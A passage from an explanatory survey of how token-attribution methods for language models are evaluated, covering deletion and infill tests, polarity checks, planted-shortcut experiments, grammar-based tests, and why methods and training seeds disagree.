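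In their main experiment, Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used four English tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics and e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They used 500 examples per dataset and kept the top 20% of tokens.

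With deletion, the average win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method, and 14 of those 18 involved gradient scores. For the review above, the gradient scores for Llama 3.1 picked out "a" instead of any of the three adjectives, and "a" lost to every random set.

Calling all 18 "worse than random" is a strong claim, however, because half of them had win rates between 45% and 50%, and the margins of error that Basu and Chakraborty report elsewhere reach about five points in either direction. The comparison also counts a tie as a loss, which lowers win rates slightly in short texts, where a random set is often identical to the highlighted one. Fewer of the 18 failed clearly. GPT-2's gradient scores on e-SNLI, for example, had a win rate of 29.5%. Even that result shows only that the highlighted words don't preserve the prediction on their own, so the gradients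 could still be right about sensitivity.

How the words were removed often mattered as much as which method had scored them:

| Model and task | Scores | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

On e-SNLI, Llama 3.2's attention scores look excellent when tested only by deletion, but worse than random when tested only by infill. On long reviews, infill gave the higher win rate, so neither test is always stricter. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention scores, the choice of test moved the win rate across 55%, the lowest value that Basu and Chakraborty accept as positive evidence.

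They recommend reporting both tests and trusting a result more when the two agree. This is sensible, but agreement would be stronger evidence if the tests had nothing in common. Both discard 80% of the text, and "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive".

A third option, replacing the removed words with a special token, can suit one model and be useless for another. On 100 short reviews, GPT-2's attention scores had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted and 12.9% when an unknown-word token replaced them. Basu and Chakraborty rule out such tokens for models of this type because the outputs become degenerate. Hase and colleagues found mask tokens to be among the best choices for BERT, whose original training included them.

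Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that resemble human ones do better. For three of the models on e-SNLI, they measured the overlap between highlighted tokens and the words people had marked as reasons. The correlation between overlap and win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model and method. With about 400 examples per model, the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more but could have missed a smaller one. The result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that a convincing map is not necessarily faithful, though it comes from a single dataset.

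### The random-set test for one prediction

Average win rates are of limited use to someone with one puzzling prediction, but the test itself works on a single text. If M is the number of random sets, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (M + 1)

A small p-value means random words would rarely do as well as the highlighted ones. With 50 random sets, it can't be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02. In the example with "gorgeous" and "seductive", a win rate of 92% means 4 of the 50 random sets did at least as well as the highlighted words, so p = 5/51, or about 0.10. Under infill, 16 sets did at least as well, so p = 17/51, or about 0.33. Neither result is statistically significant at the common threshold of 0.05, even though the preprint calls the first strong evidence of faithfulness.

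More random sets wouldn't help, because the review has only five words and therefore ten possible pairs. Even the best pair would do at least as well as itself, so its exact p-value would be 1/10. The length of the text and the number of highlighted words limit what the test can show:

| Words in the text | Highlighted words | Possible sets | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
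| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 2 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 4 | 4,845 | 0.0002 |

In a seven-word sentence, two highlighted words just reach significance if they are the best of all 21 possible pairs. Running the model on all 21 is easier than drawing 50 pairs at random, most of which would be repeats. One highlighted word in such a sentence can never reach significance, even if its score is correct, because the sentence is too short to provide enough comparisons.

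The preprint's results for BERT suggest that length matters in practice too. On long film reviews, the "significance rate", apparently the share of individual examples that pass the test, was 57.4% for gradient scores and 33.2% for attention. On short reviews, it was 11.4% for LIME and zero for the other three methods, including Integrated Gradients.

Those zeros may exaggerate the problem. Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets for BERT, so no p-value could be below 1/101. They also describe a stricter standard that corrects for testing many examples at once. If they applied this correction to all 500 examples together, at least 50 would have had to reach the lowest possible p-value before any counted as significant. The rate could therefore be zero even if the highlighted words beat every random set in dozens of examples.

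Passing the test is also easier than it sounds. Most random pairs from a short review include a word like "a" or "this", and nearly any pair of adjectives will beat those. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights random content words without using the model, would often do well. Drawing the random sets only from content words would be fairer, but "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has only four content words. These form six pairs, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.17. For a sentence this short, what-if edits with well-chosen controls are more informative than a significance test.

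### The polarity test

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and win rates all depend on which words a method ranks highest. They don't check whether a word with a positive score actually supports the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, propose a simple check:

1. Find the token with the largest score, ignoring its sign.
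2. Remove it and record the change in the probability of the predicted class.
3. Count a violation if the probability rises although the score was positive, or falls although it was negative.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine methods on text and image tasks, averaging over three ways of removing tokens. Integrated Gradients had violations in 4% of cases for one model and 23% for another. Attention weights had violations in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews and 28% on news topics. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced these figures to 2% and 3%.

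Part of the explanation is that attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a word as working against the prediction. But when Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, violations fell to 15% and 7% even though every score was still positive. The gradients had evidently also changed which word scored highest.

Violations are easy to misread for attention weights and Grad L2 Norm, which aren't designed to show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. For these scores, the test measures how often a reader would be wrong to treat a highlighted word as support. The test can also miss faults, because it checks only the top word and not the signs of the others.

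Testing one prediction takes only one extra run of the model, or three runs to try three kinds of removal. Passing the test proves little, because attention weights pass about 70% of the time on the two text datasets even though they contain no information about the direction of a word's effect. A failure is more useful because it gives the reader grounds not to describe the most prominent word on the map as a reason for the prediction, at least in the sense that removing the word would weaken the prediction.

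### Milder removal and training on masked text

The simplest reply to the off-distribution objection is to damage the text less. Comprehensiveness does less damage than sufficiency when few words are highlighted. If 4 words in a 20-word review are highlighted, comprehensiveness removes those 4, while sufficiency removes the other 16. Infill keeps the text at its original length, and hiding words from the model's attention avoids replacing them with strange symbols. These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it, and they can introduce others. For example, Basu and Chakraborty filter out replacement words that indicate a label, but acknowledge that some get through.

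A more thorough reply is to train the model on damaged text so that such text is no longer unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be uncertain about the remnants that input reduction had produced. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed, and input reduction now shortened the question about Tesla to "spend Astor money on ?" rather than "did". Hase and colleagues instead trained their models to give damaged text its original label, adding a copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random.

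After the first kind of training, the model should give a low-confidence prediction for a remnant, while after the second it should make its best guess from the words that remain. For example, if most reviews containing "chess" are negative, a remnant with only "chess" should lean towards "negative". That prediction is a reasonable definition of what a few words contribute, and the model has learned to make it from data rather than by accident.

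Hase and colleagues trained models on shortened texts, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on text with missing words. The training also reduced LIME's advantage over Integrated Gradients on sufficiency, where lower is better. On SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends, LIME scored 20.0 points and Integrated Gradients 43.8 with ordinary models, compared with 27.1 and 32.9 after the training. This suggests that most of LIME's advantage came from the way ordinary models respond to shortened text.

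The drawback is that the scores now describe a different model. If a company uses an ordinary classifier, tests on a specially trained copy don't establish why the ordinary one made its mistake. Basu and Chakraborty make this point about F-Fidelity, which trains a model further before testing explanations of it, and argue that an audit should examine the model people use. They are right about audits, but a developer who can still choose the training method can avoid the problem by using the specially trained model itself.

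*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach from the start of training. The researchers and their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring masked tokens. During training, anywhere from none to all of a text is masked, so a prompt with a few masked words resembles the model's training data. A token's importance is measured by leave-one-out, as the drop in the chosen output's logit when a mask replaces the token. The developers report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computing to train.

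Madsen and colleagues also define faithfulness more precisely than earlier work did. In their definition, scores are faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as masking tokens, and a stated tolerance ξ. They must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the change in output that the scores predict differs from the actual change by no more than ξ.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for these interventions.

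If a score predicts that masking a word will lower a logit by 1.2 and the logit falls by 1.0, the score agrees with the model at a tolerance of 0.3 but not at 0.1. On this definition, a claim that scores are faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the tolerance and the intervention. Llama 3.2's attention scores can do well under deletion and badly under infill without contradiction, because these are different interventions. Neither result would make the scores faithful in the full sense, since nobody trained Llama 3.2 on text with most of its words deleted or swapped.

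Steerling-8B's scores automatically meet the agreement condition for a single masked token, because each score is the measured effect of masking that token. The condition tests the scores only when they are used to predict something else, such as the effect of masking two words together. Training on masked text doesn't guarantee that these predictions will be accurate, because a model that handles masks perfectly can still treat two words as redundant.

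## Do the scores find a cause that was planted?

Suppose a researcher inserts the made-up word "zeroa" into thousands of film reviews and labels them all negative, regardless of their content. A classifier trained on these reviews will probably learn to label reviews containing "zeroa" negative. If it then labels "a charming zeroa film" negative, we know why and can check whether an attribution method gives "zeroa" the highest score. "Zeroa" is a planted shortcut, a cue that researchers put into training data so that they know the cause of later predictions.

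Known causes also let researchers check the test itself. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that when a method does badly on ordinary text, either its scores are wrong or the test can't detect good ones. The paper therefore adds sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deletes that word, because a second sentiment word could preserve the sentiment. The paper scores patterns inside the model rather than tokens, but the same problem arises with token scores.

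Putting a cue into the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *XAI-Units* (2025), which presents a set of tests for attribution methods, notes that an imperfectly trained model may not rely on the features that the data suggest, and uses handcrafted models to avoid this problem. Anyone testing a trained language model has to show separately that the model relies on the cue.

### How the shortcuts were planted

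Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, included such a check. They used short film reviews, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Into each dataset they planted three kinds of shortcut, built from special tokens that did not occur in the original text:

- Single token: one special token means label 0 and another means label 1.
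- Token in context: the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The last two kinds imitate shortcuts that span several words. Earlier research found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone would mean little.

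To create an example, Bastings and colleagues picked a text at random, inserted the special tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model had to learn the combination. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a summary of the research, gives an example with an ordered pair. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the label 0, for negative, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label, 1.

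The researchers then tested the models on texts that all contained a shortcut. The BERT and LSTM models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so the ordinary words did not help predict these labels. This is strong evidence that the models trained on the mixed data relied on the shortcuts. Their accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

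### Which methods found them

If a shortcut has k tokens, precision is the share of the k highest-scored tokens that belong to it, averaged over all texts. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all of the shortcut's tokens. If the two tokens of an ordered pair rank first and ninth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 9.

The table shows precision on short film reviews. The Integrated Gradients scores explain logits, and LIME used 3,000 altered texts in which an unknown-word token replaced removed words.

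| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad L2 Norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Grad · Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
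| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Random scores had a precision of at most 0.10, so every method did better than chance. But Grad L2 Norm was the best method on BERT and the worst on the LSTM. Averaged over the three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, its precision on BERT was 0.98, compared with 0.83 for LIME, 0.65 for Integrated Gradients with mask tokens and 0.44 for Grad · Input. On the LSTM, its precision was only 0.61, compared with 0.88 for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, 0.85 for LIME and 0.82 for Grad · Input.

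Gradient saturation evidently did not lower the shortcut tokens in Grad L2 Norm's ranking on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information bypass parts of a layer, make its gradients less noisy than an LSTM's.

Success on single-token shortcuts was a poor predictor of success on harder ones. On the LSTM, Grad · Input always found the single token in long reviews, but its precision fell to 0.35 for a token in context. For BERT on long reviews with a token in context, LIME had a precision of 0.77 but a mean rank of 97, so a developer who looked only at the most strongly coloured words would often have found one half of the shortcut and missed the other.

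### Small choices with large effects

On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as Grad · Input for every dataset and shortcut. Averaging 100 or 1,000 gradients was no better than using one. BERT's design may explain this. The model rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before the later layers use it. If the method shrinks the embedding before that step, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers until the embedding is almost zero, so the extra gradients add little information. If this explanation is right, a zero embedding is a poor stand-in for absent text in BERT, however small its signal may be in theory.

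The choice of output to explain also affected Integrated Gradients. With mask tokens as the baseline, precision for a single token in short reviews was 0.71 when the scores explained the logit and 0.48 when they explained the probability. More steps rarely helped, so LIT's limit of 100 steps would not have been the main problem in these experiments.

A method can work or fail depending on how it combines a token's slopes into one score. Averaging the slopes, which lets positive and negative values cancel out, reduced precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4 for single-token shortcuts in short reviews. Bastings and colleagues think this is why another research group, which used averages, found only 12% to 13% of single-token shortcuts in the same dataset.

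LIME's precision on BERT fell from 0.88 to 0.62 for a token in context when the replacement was a mask token instead of an unknown-word token. This is probably because BERT's training on the task included unknown-word tokens but not mask tokens. Hase and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar replacements therefore also applies when we know the cause of a prediction.

### Can a correct score miss the shortcut?

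A correct score can still miss a planted shortcut if the ordinary words make it redundant, as with "terrible" and "boring". In "a dull and zeroa slow onea movie", the order of the special tokens "zeroa" and "onea" means "negative", but "dull" and "slow" keep the review negative if either token is deleted. Leave-one-out may therefore correctly score both tokens near zero.

In a balanced dataset with random shortcut labels, the ordinary words will support the planted label in about half of the texts. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tested texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. Redundancy between the shortcut and the ordinary words thus probably does not explain why some methods did badly. The result also shows why a planted shortcut is easiest to interpret when the rest of the text supports a different label.

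### LIT's advice

The contrast between BERT and the LSTM probably explains PAIR's advice not to rely much on Grad · Input unless the model is an LSTM. The groups behind the experiment and the tool overlap. Jasmijn Bastings co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced LIT, and Filippova and Ebert thank that paper's first author, Ian Tenney, for helping to bring the findings into LIT. The advice and the experiment therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

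PAIR's flow chart also doesn't completely match the experiment. The chart presents Integrated Gradients as the slower method that fixes saturation, but plain Grad L2 Norm did much better on BERT in the experiment. Filippova and Ebert recommend Grad L2 Norm for checking BERT classifiers that take a single text as input.

Google's tutorial on using LIT with Gemma also uses Grad L2 Norm, which it describes as performing well "in classification and other settings". The BERT results support that description for classification, but they don't establish how well the method works on a model that writes text.

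### When grammar supplies the expected cause

When a language model predicts the next word, grammar sometimes suggests which earlier word should matter. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the verb should be singular because "consultant" is singular. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, used this kind of agreement to test importance scores. If the model predicts a singular verb, the highest-scored singular noun should outrank the highest-scored plural noun. If the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, this order should be reversed.

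Ding and Koehn built a similar test for gender. After "The bride examined the son for injuries because", the next word could be "she" or "he", and the noun that matches the predicted gender should get the higher score. Other words can make a particular verb more likely without affecting its number, as "polling station" does for "vote". To exclude such influences, they replaced the model's last layer with one that predicted only number or gender.

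They compared Grad · Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input 30 times and averages the gradients. The table shows how often each method passed. Guessing would pass about half the time.

| Test | LSTM: Grad · Input | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | LSTM: SmoothGrad | Transformer: Grad · Input | Transformer: Integrated Gradients | Transformer: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
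| Number, template sentences | 30% | 89% | 95% | 72% | 85% | 90% |
| Number, natural sentences | 45% | 82% | 78% | 55% | 73% | 84% |
| Gender, template sentences | 40% | 88% | 98% | 78% | 81% | 99% |
| Gender, natural documents | 29% | 59% | 80% | 67% | 83% | 96% |

These results differ from the planted-shortcut results in two ways. Grad · Input did worse than guessing on the LSTM and better on the transformer, the reverse of what Bastings and colleagues found. Ding and Koehn also tried the length of the gradient in a preliminary study, where it did much worse than Grad · Input. A rule such as "Grad · Input for LSTMs, Grad L2 Norm for transformers" therefore doesn't carry over from classifiers to language models.

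The grammar results deserve less weight partly because nobody checked whether the models followed the grammar. In one example, "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", a transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave "recovery" a higher score than the subject, "fact". The methods may be wrong, or the model may have got the right answer from the wrong noun. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, and the result counts as a pass because "recovery" is singular too.

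The expected cause is even less certain when the model makes an error. A plural noun may have caused a model to wrongly predict a plural verb, but the model may also just tend to predict plural verbs. So Ding and Koehn call this a test of plausibility. A planted shortcut supports a stronger conclusion because researchers can compare models that had the chance to learn it with models that didn't.

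To test faithfulness separately, Ding and Koehn replaced nouns with others of the same gender or number and checked whether the scores stayed similar. For the transformer, SmoothGrad's scores had an average correlation of about 0.6 on the number templates and 0.8 on the gender templates. Stable scores are desirable but can still be wrong. One combination of model and method gave similar scores before and after a replacement but favoured the noun of the wrong gender in both sentences.

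### Do the rankings hold on other language models?

The special tokens used by Bastings and colleagues are unusually easy to learn. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, an older model, to classify film reviews and planted more natural cues in the training data. They made one actor's name appear only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original one.

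The researchers then compared this name's scores with those of random names in the same 1,000 positive reviews. LIME separated the two groups better than Integrated Gradients, which agrees with the BERT results. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It selects the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that most affect the label, and multiplies each token's attention weight by the label information that the head takes from it. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processed these same shortcuts, so it had an advantage. They did not test Grad L2 Norm.

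This shortcut is more realistic but makes the right answer less certain for any one review. The model classified more than half of the positive reviews correctly despite the misleading name. In those reviews, the name could have shifted the logits without changing the predicted label, or it could have had little effect.

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) puts the known cause in the prompt. The models had to work out a rule from examples, nearly all of which fitted two rules. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to double the letters or to add two. One more example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. An attribution method should give this example the highest total score, or at least one of the two highest. The second highest is acceptable because a model has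 to compare this example with another one.

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested six versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and kept only the questions that the models answered correctly. Among the gradient methods, the gradient's length usually worked best and Integrated Gradients worst. This partly supports the BERT ranking and LIT's choice for Gemma, although the team measured length by adding up the absolute slopes, not by Grad L2 Norm's formula. But no method worked reliably on all tasks, and gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models.

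Erasing each example in turn worked best overall, but it was far from perfect. In one task, the model had to choose either the letter in a certain position or the letter that differed from the rest. Without the decisive example, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters still answered 98% of the questions correctly when position was the right rule, but only 0.5% when the differing letter was right, so position was evidently its default. When the default was right, erasing the decisive example rarely changed the answer, and erasure ranked that example first in only 56% of cases.

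Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues treat this as a possible limitation of erasure. One could equally say that the test was wrong to expect the decisive example to rank first for those questions, since the model would have given the same answer without it. Default rules don't explain every failure, though. In two other tasks the model preferred one rule by roughly two to one, but erasure ranked the decisive example first in 92% of cases in one task and 51% in the other.

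Researchers can plant whole passages in longer prompts. *TracLLM* (2025) tested whether several scoring methods, including leave-one-out and Shapley values, could find malicious instructions hidden in a long context. Each method did well in some settings, but none was consistently best. Combining their scores matched or beat the best single method.

The more recent tests therefore support parts of the old ranking, such as the weak results of Integrated Gradients on transformers, but they don't show that one method is best overall. They also mostly don't cover the newest models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the models in the prompt experiment date from 2023 and 2024.

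### From planted shortcuts to ordinary predictions

A planted shortcut is strong enough to override everything else in the text. Suppose it adds 8 to the logit being explained and no other word adds more than 1. A method whose scores are off by up to 1 will still rank the shortcut first. In an ordinary review, ten words might each add between 0.3 and 0.9, and the same errors could put them in almost any order. High precision on planted shortcuts shows that a method can find a dominant cause, but gives little reason to trust its ranking of many weak ones.

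Precision also doesn't measure whether the signs and sizes of the scores are right, so a method can rank a word correctly while greatly exaggerating its effect. Interactions are another problem, because when the planted cause is an ordered pair of tokens, even a perfect map highlights both without showing that their order matters.

The experiment is hard to apply to a single salience map, mainly because it starts with a known shortcut. It measures how often the method ranks that shortcut first, but someone reading a map starts from the top-ranked word and wants to know whether the model relied on it. Every map has a top-ranked word, even when the prediction has no dominant cause, so a precision of 0.99 doesn't mean that the top word is the cause 99% of the time.

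Estimating how often a high-scoring word is a false alarm also requires texts in which the special token has no effect. Bastings and colleagues included such texts in the training data, but they reported precision only for texts with a complete shortcut. The comparison with random actor names comes closer to such an estimate, because it shows whether a method scores a name higher when the model has learned to associate it with a label.

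Failure is easier to interpret. If a method often misses a single token that controls a classifier's predictions, a developer has little reason to use it to search for unknown shortcuts in a similar classifier. Results vary so much between models that the safest approach is to repeat the experiment with the same type of model, similar texts and the exact settings the developer plans to use. Even then, the test examines a copy with a planted shortcut, so explaining the original model's prediction still requires testing what-if edits to the text on that model.

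## Why do methods disagree about the same sentence?

Different attribution methods often produce conflicting importance maps for the same sentence. In PAIR's example, a review of a film with a female lead, Grad L2 Norm, Integrated Gradients and LIME all marked "hampered" as important. But Integrated Gradients and LIME gave "actress" opposite signs.

Disagreements between methods are common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

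### Measures of disagreement

Nearly all of the data scientists said that the sizes of different methods' scores can't be compared directly. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these habits. Suppose two methods explain why a classifier called a review negative:

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
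| "this" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "movie" | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| "was" | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "terrible" | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| "and" | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| "boring" | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The next table compares the two maps, ranking words by the absolute value of their scores. The top-k measures use k = 3.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k words that both methods have in common | 3/3 = 1 |
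| Sign agreement | share of the top k words that both methods include with the same sign | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | share of the top k words in the same position on both lists | 0/3 = 0 |
| Kendall's τ | word pairs in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, divided by all pairs | (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47 |

The same two maps agree completely on one measure and not at all on another. If the scores are ranked with their signs kept, "movie" comes last for method B and τ falls to 0.20. A claim that two methods disagree therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

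Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic. They looked at each method's top 11 words (k = 11), a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is very strict, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word out of position. Random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02. Plain gradients and Grad · Input had a feature agreement of 0.61, so they shared about seven of their top 11 words, compared with fewer than three by chance.

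*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) used Kendall's τ to compare methods on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table shows the average τ for short film reviews. DeepLIFT compares the numbers inside the model with those for a baseline input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two ways of approximating Shapley values.

| Methods | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
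| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.05 means that two methods put about 53% of word pairs in the same order, barely more than chance. But most of these pairs may contain only unimportant words. Suppose two methods rank the same two words of a 20-word review first and second, then order the other 18 at random. They agree on the important words, yet their average τ is 37/190, or about 0.19. Neely and colleagues show a review on which nearly all the methods highlight "technically" and their maps look similar, although the average τ is 0.01.

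### Different definitions and joint effects

Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things. Take the weighted sum f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. The gradients are 3 and 1, so a gradient method ranks x₁ first. Grad · Input gives 0.3 and 2, so it ranks x₂ first. Both rankings are correct because the output is more sensitive to x₁, but x₂ contributes more to it.

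Krishna and colleagues found this division in data about criminal defendants and loan applicants. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Grad · Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but neither plain gradients nor SmoothGrad agreed well with Grad · Input or Integrated Gradients. We would expect this if some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contributions relative to a baseline. The division was less clear for news sentences, where all the gradient methods gave fairly similar results.

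Methods with similar aims can also divide joint effects differently. On the LSTM, the τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for short film reviews and 0.73 for long ones. For three tasks that involve comparing two sentences, it was only 0.50, 0.29 and 0.25. A plausible explanation is that comparing sentences depends on combinations of words, which single scores can't show well. Neely and colleagues didn't measure interactions, so this is unproven. It also doesn't explain why agreement on DistilBERT was weak for nearly every pair of methods on every task.

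The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP (τ = 0.04) is harder to justify, because if both estimate the same Shapley values, at least one is probably far off on many reviews.

### Baselines and sampling noise

Even a single method can give different scores for the same input when its baseline changes. Bilodeau and colleagues tried Integrated Gradients with two baselines, one with every feature set to zero and the other with every feature at its minimum. In their experiments on tables and images, the zero baseline was generally worse for predicting how changing one feature would affect the model's output. They point out that choosing the right baseline for a task in advance requires detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

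Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT disagreed on DistilBERT in Neely and colleagues' study. Both methods used the padding token as the baseline, so different baselines don't explain the disagreement. Sampling noise doesn't either, because neither method draws random samples.

Random sampling adds noise to LIME and Kernel SHAP scores, and a user can estimate how much by running the method twice with different seeds. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.64, each set correlates at about 0.8 with the scores that unlimited samples would give, since 0.8² = 0.64. The expected correlation with any other method is then at most about 0.8. Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the scores to settle or far more than earlier research recommended, and still found severe disagreement, so noise was probably not the main cause in their study. It may be the main cause for someone who runs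 LIME with few samples.

### Different training seeds

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change the importance scores for a sentence even if the data, the attribution method and the predicted label stay the same. The seed sets details such as the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training texts.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of each of four transformers on four datasets, changing only the initial parameter values. Where both copies predicted the same label, they compared the 25% of tokens that scored highest in each copy. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, averaged 0.68 for Grad L2 Norm, 0.65 for Kernel SHAP and 0.56 for Integrated Gradients. For lists of equal length,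 0.56 means that the copies shared about 72% of their top tokens.

The copies nearly always predict the same label, but Zafar and colleagues overstate this by calling them almost functionally equivalent. One copy might classify "a dull and boring film" as negative because of "dull" and the other because of "boring", and then their maps should differ. The paper suggests that redundant words may be one cause of the instability.

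A second comparison gives more reason to doubt gradient scores. Zafar and colleagues randomized the classification layers, which turn the model's text representations into a label. Grad L2 Norm's top tokens still had a similarity of 0.69 with those of the trained model, as high as between two trained copies. For Kernel SHAP, the similarity fell to 0.29. The researchers left the rest of each transformer unchanged, so the gradients may still have reflected what the model had learned about language. But the similarity between trained copies is poor evidence that gradient scores reveal what the classifier learned about the task.

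In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 models per dataset and used a form of LRP that always returns the same scores for the same model and text. In the simplest task, ten-word sentences belonged to one class if they contained "John" and to the other if they contained "James". The scores were almost identical across 100 equally accurate models, and only the name scored high.

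Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that the classes differed only in whether "John" appeared. For sentences without "John", the average correlation between one model's scores and the mean of the other models' scores fell to about 0.7. The models classified these sentences by the absence of "John", and a salience map can't highlight a missing word. The scores still weren't random. Words near the beginning, the end or the replaced word tended to score highest, and a reader could easily mistake one of them for the model's reason.

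Other estimates of the problem vary. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that random starting values had a limited effect on BERT's scores, which varied more in longer sentences. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared attention-based scores for 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens across ten variants of a model. The order of the two scores in a pair was unstable for 88% of pairs after random changes to the model's weights, but for only 14.5% after fine-tuning. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and attention weights are a doubtful measure of importance.

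Seed effects matter most to someone drawing conclusions about the training data or a type of model. A different map from a retrained copy doesn't show that the original map was wrong about the original model.

### Preferences for positions and punctuation

Some methods may favour certain positions or tokens regardless of what the text means. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this with meaningless 20-token texts and random labels, so there was no reason to favour any token or position. One dataset mixed the tokens "table", "the" and a full stop, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order.

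Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model with a similar purpose, ten times each on 8,000 texts per dataset. The models' accuracy was at chance level, as intended. They then recorded which token each of six methods ranked first in each of 1,000 new texts.

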